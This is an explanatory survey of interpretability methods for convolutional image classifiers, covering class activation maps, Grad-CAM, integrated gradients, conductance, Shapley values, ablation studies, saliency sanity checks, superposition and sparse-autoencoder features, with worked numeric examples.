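The network scores A 0.9 higher than B. As with the 3 that looks like an 8, the brightest unit (unit 1) contributes nothing to this margin. Unit 2 contributes the most to the score for A, but almost as much to the score for B. Unit 3 lowers the score for A, yet it adds 0.8 to the margin because it lowers the score for B even more. A tool that ranked units by their contribution to A would put unit 3 last.

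The contributions to A explain why its score is 1.5. The last column explains why the network predicted A, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The values in that column are also more stable than the contributions to A. Adding 1 to unit 1's weight for every class would raise its contribution to A from 0.5 to 5.5, but would not change any probability or any contribution to the margin.

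The drawback of a margin is that the user has to pick a second class. The runner-up is a natural choice, but a unit that separates a husky from a wolf may not help separate a husky from a teapot.

### Class activation maps

The averages hide where in the image each unit responded. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, recover the positions by doing the same sum in a different order. Instead of averaging each map and then adding up the units, they add up the units at each position:

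M_c(i, j) = Σ w(k, c) · a_k(i, j),

where a_k(i, j) is the activation of unit k at row i and column j. The grid M_c is the class activation map. Its mean is the class score, apart from the bias, which they set to zero. They then enlarge the map to the size of the image.

Suppose each of the three maps in the example has 2 by 2 neurons. Unit 1 has an activation of 5 everywhere, unit 2 has 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and unit 3 has 8 in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere. The means are still 5, 1 and 2.

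| Position | Map for A | Map for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8.5 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −3.5 | −6.7 | 3.2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The bottom right corner decided the classification, because it lowered the score for B much more than the score for A. A viewer who saw only the map for A would credit the top left instead, where both maps are brightest. Subtracting one map from the other reveals the effect of the bottom right, but heatmap tools usually show one class at a time.

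The formula works only if the network computes the class scores directly from the averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues therefore removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGG, and some convolutional layers from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), then trained the shortened networks further. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

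"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" tested its maps by drawing a box around the largest region above 20% of a map's maximum and comparing it with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. With five guesses per image, the best version, which was trained without boxes, had an error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with them.

However, testing whether a map finds the object does not show whether the map explains the network's decision. If a network recognises a tench by the hands holding it, a correct map should highlight the hands, but the test would count that as a mistake.

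### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, produces similar heatmaps without changing the network. It replaces the weight w(k, c) with an average derivative:

α(k, c) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂s_c/∂a_k(i, j),

where Z is the number of positions in the map and each derivative measures how sensitive the score is to one neuron. The heatmap is then

L_c(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k, c) · a_k(i, j)).

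If the network averages its maps just before the output, the derivative is w(k, c)/Z at every position. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map up to a constant factor, with the negative values removed. In other networks it still works as an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on VGG16 located objects about as well as class activation maps on the shortened VGG, with 56.5% error against 57.2% when allowed one guess. It also kept the original network's better classification accuracy.

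Removing the negative values erases the bottom right corner of the example from both maps, although that corner supplied most of the margin. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative positions probably belong to other classes, and their method located objects less accurately without this step. That is a good reason to remove negative values when locating an object, but not when explaining a choice between two classes.

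Averaging the derivatives can give a channel zero weight even when it affects the class score. Suppose the score rises with windows in the top row of a 3 by 3 map and falls with windows in the bottom row, as in the car detector. The derivatives are 1, 0 and −1 by row, so their average is 0. If an image has an activation of 1 along the top row, the channel adds 3 to the score, but Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's map by 0.

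### Working back through earlier layers

The simplest measure for a neuron in an earlier layer is gradient times activation:

contribution = a · ∂s/∂a.

For a channel, a program adds up gradient times activation over all positions. The result is exact if the score is a weighted sum of the activations. But ReLUs introduce thresholds, and near a threshold the measure can be badly wrong. If a later neuron computes max(0, a − 1) from an activation a of 1.1, its output is only 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1. If the later neuron instead computes min(a, 1) and a is 2, the neuron has reached its ceiling and gradient times activation is 0, even though setting a to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

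#### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by looking at the gradient along a path instead of only at the end. The path runs from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image x:

IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

This gives the contribution of pixel i. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend it to hidden neurons with a measure they call conductance:

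Cond(a) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂a) · (∂a/∂x_i) dt,

where the sum runs over the pixels. In practice, a program brightens the image in small steps from black. At each step it multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the current gradient, and then it adds up the products. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives the equivalence between conductance and this kind of path calculation on the hidden neurons themselves.

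If the activation of the neuron with the ceiling rises from 0 to 2 in four steps of 0.5, the gradient of min(a, 1) is 1 for the first two steps and 0 for the last two. The conductance is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1, which correctly matches the total change in min(a, 1). More generally, the conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

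#### Ablation and Shapley values

Ablation is more direct because it measures a real change in the output. A program sets a unit's activation to zero, runs the rest of the network again and records how far the class score drops, testing one unit at a time.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, take combinations into account. They treat the units as players who join a team in random order. A unit's value is the average change in the result when it joins:

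φ(k) = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {k}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

Here n is the number of units, V(S) is the result with only the units in S working, and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain unit k. The binomial coefficient C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of size |S|, so every set size counts equally.

#### Two units, either of which is enough

These measures agree in the last layer. With zero as the baseline, they all give the contributions in the first table. Further back, they can differ even for two units. Suppose a and b are the activations of detectors for the left and right eye, and the score is

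y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

With a = b = 1, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so y is 1. Changing a slightly leaves the ReLU's output at 0, so the gradient is 0. Setting a to zero also leaves y at 1, because the ReLU then receives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The same is true of b. Both measures therefore give each eye a contribution of zero, even though y would fall to 0 if both were set to zero.

Integrated gradients raises both activations together from 0. When both are at t, the ReLU's input is 1 − 2t. The gradient is 1 until t reaches one half and 0 after that, so each unit gets one half. The Shapley calculation also gives each unit one half, because the first unit to join raises y from 0 to 1, the second adds nothing, and each unit comes first in half of the orders.

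The measures disagree in a different way when the network needs both units. For example, a network can compute y = min(a, b) as a − ReLU(a − b), which gives 1 when a = 1 and b = 3.

| Measure | Either unit is enough, a = b = 1 | Both units are necessary, a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Ablation of one unit | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
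| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Every entry in the last column is correct under some definition of contribution. Only a change in a would raise the output above 1, so in that sense the output is 1 because of a. Removing either unit would also reduce the output to 0. Shapley values split the credit between the two units because neither can raise the output above 0 alone.

A contribution of one half also doesn't show how much the score would fall if the unit were removed. For the score y = (a + b)/2, when a and b are both 1, the two methods again give each unit one half. Removing one unit lowers this score from 1 to one half, but in the eye example it leaves the score unchanged. A tool that shows only the contributions would make these two networks look the same.

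#### Can axioms settle the choice?

Researchers often defend a measure by listing the properties a good one should have and proving that only theirs has them all. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) require that a unit which never changes the result gets zero, that interchangeable units get equal values, that a unit's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each, and that the values of all units add up to the total. These conditions lead to the Shapley formula.

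Researchers made similar claims for integrated gradients, but Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, reports that later work found counterexamples. Lundstrom proves new versions with stronger conditions, such as a requirement called proportionality. A designer can use a proof like this to see what they are committing to, but someone who doesn't care about proportionality has no reason to accept the result that depends on it.

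Some faster methods give up one of these properties. DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), needs only one backward pass. It can replace a ReLU's gradient with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a reference. In the eye example, the input falls from 1 to −1 and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is one half and DeepLIFT gives the same answer as integrated gradients.

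The weakness is that two networks with identical outputs can get different results. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which always have the same value. For inputs of 3 and 1, DeepLIFT's ratios give 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

Another option is to change the network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) trains versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 without biases. Doubling the brightness of an image then doubles every activation and every score, so the gradient is the same at every brightness from black to the actual image. Gradient times input therefore equals integrated gradients and takes a fraction of the computation. The formula min(a, b) has no constant term, and the two measures give the same result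 for it in the table. Shapley values still differ from both, so removing the biases doesn't settle how to share credit.

### Removing units from real networks

An experimenter who removes a unit has to replace its activation with some value, and the measured contribution depends on that value. The usual choice is zero, which measures the effect of the unit's signal being present. In the first example, unit 3 supplies 0.8 of the margin by this measure. Another choice is the unit's average activation over all images, which measures the effect of what is unusual about this image. If that average is 2, the same as unit 3's activation in the example, the replacement changes nothing and the contribution is 0.

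Ghorbani and Zou prefer setting a unit's activation to its mean rather than to zero, because the mean preserves the average signal that later layers receive. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both on a network for small photographs and found that using the mean did more damage, probably because many units are inactive on most images. If a unit has an activation of 100 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1. Setting it to zero changes its activation on only one of the hundred images, while setting it to the mean changes it on all of them.

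#### Checking the measures for single images

Dhamdhere and colleagues used ablation to check other measures of contribution in GoogLeNet on 100 photographs. For each photograph and measure, they took the ten highest-ranked channels and compared each channel's value on that measure with the drop in the class score when they silenced that channel.

| Measure | Correlation with the drop in score |
|---|---|
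| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

The last row is evidence against displays that rank channels by brightness. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. As Dhamdhere and colleagues note, removing one unit at a time is almost the same as measuring a gradient, so this test favours gradient times activation. If either of two channels is enough to sustain the class score, both gradient times activation and the removal test will miss them.

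Removing several channels together is a better test in that respect. Silencing channels in order of conductance changed the classification after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels. Choosing channels by the average gradient was much less effective, since removing ten of them changed the classification of only five photographs.

#### Overall accuracy

Other researchers remove a unit and measure the effect on a whole collection of images. Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They defined selectivity as

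(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is the mean over all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5.

Selective units were not especially important. In a network that reads digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network with ten classes it was −0.428, meaning that removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or generating images for them, may be misleading. They also note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

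#### Accuracy on one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argue that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Every class had the same number of test images, so these two classes account for about half of the overall drop.

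In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered some class's result by over ten points for more than half of the units, so the bed unit wasn't an exception. Picking the worst of 365 results will always turn up some large drops by chance, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random combinations of units. Removing these combinations did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single units. Selectivity was again a poor guide to overall damage, but it did predict the damage to the worst-hit class.

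This resolves much of the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues, but not all of it. A unit that matters to only one class in 365 can hardly affect overall accuracy. In a ten-class network, however, losing one class completely would lower overall accuracy by up to ten percentage points, which should be easy to notice. The ten-class result therefore needs another explanation, such as other units carrying the same information.

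The effect of removing a unit also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues randomly switched off half of the units in that layer during training, removing a single unit afterwards did much less damage to any class. A small effect in an ablation experiment may therefore mean that many other units can do the removed unit's job.

Two follow-ups from 2019 are consistent with this. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found some units that matter to most classes, some that matter to only a few, and some that don't matter at all. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues again concluded that interpretable units aren't critical to how well a network generalises, which is a claim about the network as a whole.

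#### Twenty units for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so quirks of the test images couldn't influence the ranking.

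| Units removed, of 512 | Ski resorts against all other places (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns use different scales. The first is balanced accuracy, which gives ski resorts and everything else equal weight, so a network that never labelled an image "ski resort" would still score 50%. If the network almost never labels another place as a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means it recognises about 7%.

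Removing 20 units therefore nearly eliminates the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places, but barely affects the other classes. Keeping only those 20 preserves most of that ability. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

These are some of the strongest results about units in convolutional networks, because they test both whether a group of units is necessary and whether it is nearly sufficient. However, they describe a class as a whole. The tree unit may contribute nothing to the score for a particular photograph of a ski resort without trees.

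Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes match everyday concepts better than those important to one class or none. Units with clear automatic labels are therefore a reasonable place to start when looking for important ones.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, dividing the network's overall accuracy among them. There are 2 to the power of 17,216 possible sets of filters, too many to test, so their program removes filters one at a time in random orders and records the change in accuracy after each removal. It ends each pass once the network is so damaged that further removals make no difference, and it uses most of its computation on filters that might belong to the top 100.

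Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about twice as many filters to lower accuracy as much when they ranked them by conductance. For the class "carousel", accuracy was 8% after removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value and 40% after removing the top 20 by conductance.

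The comparison somewhat favours Neuron Shapley, which is both calculated and tested by removing filters. Conductance is calculated along a path from a black image to a real one, so there is no strong reason to expect it to do better on this test. But Neuron Shapley is clearly better for finding the filters a network can't do without.

A filter can also have a high value without being evidence for a class. Many of the top filters are in early layers and respond to simple features such as white areas or vertical stripes. Almost everything later in the network depends on them, so losing one may disrupt thousands of later neurons even if the feature it detects does not help distinguish that class from others.

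Ghorbani and Zou also used negative values to repair a network that classifies faces by gender. Removing the filters that hurt accuracy the most raised it from 54.7% to 81.9% for Black women, and from 84.9% to 91.7% over a test set with equal numbers from four groups. In another test, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an adversarial attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could still design a new attack.

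### Sanity checks for heatmaps

A heatmap can look right even if it has little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a simple test. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. The experimenter can randomise the layers cumulatively, from the output backwards, or one layer at a time.

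A pure gradient should easily pass a test that randomises the network's weights. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is just the weights, so new weights give a new map. If the gradient is multiplied by the input, however, the map can keep the input's shape whatever the weights are. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is 0, and so is its product with any gradient, so the digit's outline remains. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a 3 that stays visible in a map of gradient times input. In the same study, layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that passes credit backwards through the layers, still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of VGG had random weights.

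The same can happen with hidden units. Randomising the later layers does not change an earlier layer's activations, so a map of gradient times activation may keep its shape.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to randomising the weights. It also found a weakness in this test, which is that the outcome depends on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

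*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the more basic objection that a map can keep its shape without being wrong, because in a photograph with one large object, a good explanation and an outline of the object may look alike. The study therefore combined several objects in each image and made the label depend on only one of them. Both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, passed the check on these tasks, so it gave no reason to prefer either method.

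I take the check to be useful mainly for rejecting methods, and even then the images matter. 

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights. A program that used the weights as the seed for random noise would pass perfectly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. Its maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and the paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish that.

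Researchers now apply sanity checks to descriptions of units as well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) does so, and defines a unit broadly as any single number a network computes from its input, including a weighted combination of neurons. The formulas for contributions also apply to these combinations. With gradient times activation, for example, a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions.

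### Contributions in an interface

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents web displays that show units' contributions next to pictures of what the units detect. For a photograph classified as a Labrador retriever, the user sees the channels of a GoogLeNet layer that contributed most, each with its feature visualisation. Hovering over a channel, such as one for floppy ears, shows where in the photograph it was active and which classes it supports. Clicking on it leads to the earlier channels that contributed to it and the later ones it supports.

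One of the displays compares two possible classes, so viewers can see a unit like number 3 in the first example, which is an advantage over an ordinary heatmap.

These displays calculate contribution as gradient times activation, so a channel whose effect has levelled off may appear to contribute nothing. For the displays of positions, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also altered the gradient of max pooling, because the true gradient produced distracting checkerboard patterns. If a pooling block contains 3 and 1, their version sends three quarters of the gradient to the 3 and a quarter to the 1, whereas the true gradient goes entirely to the 3. The resulting picture is cleaner but no longer shows exactly how a small change in activation would affect the class score.

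They acknowledge that no method was clearly right, so they chose a simple one and designed the displays so that a better method could replace it. They consider contributions between neighbouring layers reliable because the step between them is almost linear. Across more distant layers, the result can depend on the path from the baseline, although in their experience this was a smaller problem for high-level units than for pixels.

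Adding up neurons' contributions loses information, because a total for each channel hides the positions and a total for each position hides the channels. Showing every neuron would avoid both problems but leave the user with tens of thousands of numbers. One compromise is to group neurons that tend to be active together in one image, although the groups have to be recalculated for every image.

#### Covering and editing the image

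Most headset tools instead let users change the image. In Caffe2Unity, the user draws a black rectangle over part of a photograph with a hand controller, and AlexNet classifies the result. The program also displays Shapley values for regions of the image at three convolutional layers, with red for regions that support a class and blue for those that count against it.

In one example, AlexNet correctly classified a photograph of a weasel, and the red areas were concentrated on the face. When a black rectangle covered the most important part, the answer changed to "guinea pig". "Notebook" also scored higher than "weasel", apparently because the rectangle looked like a notebook. The choice of replacement is again a problem, because a black patch removes the face but also adds a large black object, and the change in the score combines both effects. Trying a blurred or grey patch as well would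 help the user separate the two effects.

DeepVisionVR gained similar functions in 2023. *Immersive Neural Network Exploration* (2023) describes a sensitivity module in which the user edits pixels inside the headset and sees how the output changes. The update also added integrated gradients, occlusion and a related method called GradientShap, and a tool for creating adversarial images.

Editing an image tests the network's behaviour directly, and a beginner can understand it without formulas, but it reveals less about individual units. If painting over a wheel lowers both the activation of a wheel channel and the score for "car", the user still has to run the unedited photograph with that channel switched off to find out whether the channel caused the drop in score, as with the hand channels in Summit's tench graph.

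## Features spread over many units

Browsers that list units one by one, automatic labels and diagrams of connections between channels all depend on the assumption that each unit detects something of its own. But a network can also spread what it detects over several units. A catalogue may then contain an accurate picture of every unit and still miss what the layer represents.

### Two features on the diagonals

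Suppose a layer keeps track of two properties of an image patch. Its colour, c, runs from −1 for blue to 1 for orange, and the direction of its stripes, e, runs from −1 for horizontal to 1 for vertical. Researchers call such properties features. The layer could have one unit for each, but training might instead produce two units with these sums before the ReLU:

u₁ = c + e and u₂ = c − e.

On a graph with one axis per unit, changing the patch's colour moves it along one diagonal, and changing the direction of its stripes moves it along the other. Feature visualisation would produce a picture of orange vertical stripes for unit 1 and orange horizontal stripes for unit 2. Both pictures are correct, but neither shows that the layer measures colour and stripe direction separately.

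Both measurements are easy to recover, since (u₁ + u₂)/2 = c and (u₁ − u₂)/2 = e. Each of these weighted combinations of units defines a direction in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A single unit also defines a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the others.

ReLU can erase information stored along the diagonals. For a blue patch without stripes, both sums are −1, and ReLU turns them into 0. A patch with neither colour nor stripes also gives 0 and 0, so the next layer receives the same input for both patches.

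### More features than units

In this example, turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. If a layer represents more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition, no rotation can do that. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* that a network might use superposition because natural images generally contain more features than a network has units.

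Two units can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adds the products.

| Features present | Sums in the two units | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
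| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, a ReLU after the reading sets the two negative values to zero, leaving the correct result. When A and B are both present, their readings are half as strong as they should be, and when all three features are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. It also gets easier in large layers. In a layer of 512 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√512, or 4%, so one feature barely changes the reading of another.

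Superposition would explain why some units are polysemantic, like the ResNet-50 channel that responds to both snow and dogs. But polysemantic units don't prove that a layer is in superposition. The two units for colour and stripes are also mixed, even though they represent only two features.

### The case for units

The main argument for looking at units is that ReLU acts on each of them separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which reversible linear changes to a layer's sums the next layer can always undo after the ReLU. It can undo only reordering the units and multiplying each unit's sum by a positive number. It can't undo a 45-degree rotation, for example. This distinguishes the unit axes from other directions, but doesn't guarantee that they match anything a person would recognise.

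Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether people's concepts match single units better than they match random combinations of units. They randomly rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, which replaced its 256 channels with 256 random combinations at right angles to one another. Their program then labelled the combinations in the same way as the channels. After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

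The rotation didn't remove any information. The extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), retrained the later layers of an AlexNet and reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The rotation came after the ReLU and pooling, so the retrained layers could compensate for it. When Godfrey and colleagues rotated the sums before the ReLU in a small network, retraining recovered much less accuracy than it did after they swapped and rescaled units.

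These results contradict *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that any random direction was about as interpretable as a unit. That conclusion was based on the images that activated each direction most strongly, including handwritten digits. The extended Network Dissection study suggests that this method can mislead because the images that most strongly activated some random combinations, such as one matched to heads, looked consistent, but the match was worse over the whole collection.

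Godfrey and colleagues also repeated the rotation test to see whether ReLU was responsible. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the share of units that matched a concept. It made no difference in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this ReLU, more units matched a concept after rotation than before. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation than the ordinary ResNet-50. ReLU therefore seems to make features more likely to line up with units during training.

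However, the rotation test compares units only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. Suppose a feature is spread equally over five of the 256 channels. Its overlap with each of those channels is 1/√5, or 0.45, while its overlap with a random direction is typically 1/√256, or 0.06. The five channels would score far higher than random directions even though none of them matches the feature well.

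### The case for other directions

A fairer test compares units with directions that a program has chosen to fit the activations. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) did this with human participants. Its March 2026 version reports three online experiments on ResNet-50 and VGG16, with 481 participants and 16,835 answers. The experiments compared 80 units from each network with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation, the method also used to produce the texture factors in *Visualizing Weights*.

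Each participant saw either only units or only learned directions, and did the same kind of matching task as in Borowski and colleagues' study. Colin and colleagues added a control for a semantic confound in earlier versions of this test. Participants who saw learned directions consistently did better than those who saw units, especially in deeper layers.

Colin and colleagues found ResNet-50 more interpretable than VGG16 only when they compared the learned directions rather than individual units. ResNet-50's features are spread over more units, so comparing units puts it at a disadvantage. The same problem could affect Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks, which used only units.

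The experiments still tested how well people recognise strong responses. For units, the nine examples came from the 150 images, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most. Oikarinen and Weng found that a unit's effect on the output is spread over far more images than these 150, and the same may be true of learned directions.

A well-chosen rotation can improve interpretability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) reports that the principal components of AlexNet's activations are significantly more interpretable than its units and strongly affect its output. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so switching to them is also a rotation. Together with the 80% drop after a random rotation, this suggests that AlexNet's units are more interpretable than random directions but not the most interpretable directions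 available.

Other methods choose different directions. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary independently and don't have to be at right angles. On artificial edge filters, it recovered all three properties built into them: frequency, angle and phase. Principal components missed the angle, and non-negative matrix factorisation found none. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent components also showed all seven properties the researchers expected, such as edge angle and green against red. But the researchers acknowledge the risk in judging the pictures themselves when they knew what they were looking for.

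Klindt and colleagues replaced human judges with a program that scores a direction by how similar the five images that activate it most strongly are. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 for small photographs, directions from K-means clustering scored higher than the 256 channels and higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder (−0.0159 against −0.0188 on an arbitrary scale). The score may favour clustering, because K-means groups images with similar activations, and these often look alike. Clusters also scored higher than units in untrained networks, so learning can't explain the whole difference.

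*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) has a similar problem. It finds that activations are more similar to the directions its clustering produces than to the directions of individual units. This is expected because the clustering derives each direction from such activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

K-means and principal components usually find no more directions than there are units, although K-means can. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can find many more. It reads a layer's activations at one position, x, and calculates the strength of each feature in a large dictionary:

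f_i = max(0, Σ E(i, k) · x_k + h_i),

where E contains learned weights and h_i is a bias. It then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i · d_i,

where d_i is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Training adjusts E, h, b and the directions to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

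If one feature gives two units an activation of 1 each, a dictionary that copies the units needs two features, each with a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a direction of length 1 along the diagonal needs only one feature, with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training will therefore tend to find the diagonal if the units often respond together.

The penalty also makes features too weak. In this example, it lowers the best strength from 1.41 to 1.41 − λ/2, which is 1.31 when λ = 0.2, even though the direction is exactly right. Some autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features at each position, but then a patch of plain sky gets as many features as a crowded street.

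### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. The training data were activations at ten positions in each ImageNet training image, and training went through about five billion activations in total. Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often because most positions respond weakly. Each autoencoder had between two and eight times as many features as its layer had units.

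Researchers had studied the curve-detecting units in the layer mixed3b in detail, and knew that some curve orientations had no dedicated unit. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some learned features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations between those the known units detect.

A dictionary can also split a polysemantic unit. Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three features most closely tied to it, two each detected one of the curves and the third detected both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties (larger λ). The double feature got weaker and the two single ones got stronger. This supports the suspicion, but also shows that the user's choice of λ affects which features appear.

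These are selected examples, and Gorton does not claim to have tested the pattern systematically. The dictionaries for mixed3a and mixed3b also covered only one of each layer's parallel branches, so they missed parts of some features. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b, even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight on the branch with 5 by 5 filters, and many were spread more widely.

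### One curve feature or many

The new curve detectors may be parts of a larger feature. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that a feature can be a range of values instead of a single direction. Their method groups directions into blocks and keeps only a few blocks at each image position, but lets the values within those blocks vary freely. A block's strength shows how much of the feature is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the feature it is.

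In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves of every orientation. The block had room for 16 dimensions, but three repeating patterns accounted for most of its variation. As the curve turns through 360 degrees, the first pattern completes one cycle, the second two and the third three. They account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation respectively. Because the second pattern repeats every half turn, it is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. On this view, each unit and each sparse-autoencoder feature responds to a slice of one continuous feature, and the number of curve detectors in a dictionary partly reflects how finely the method divides that feature.

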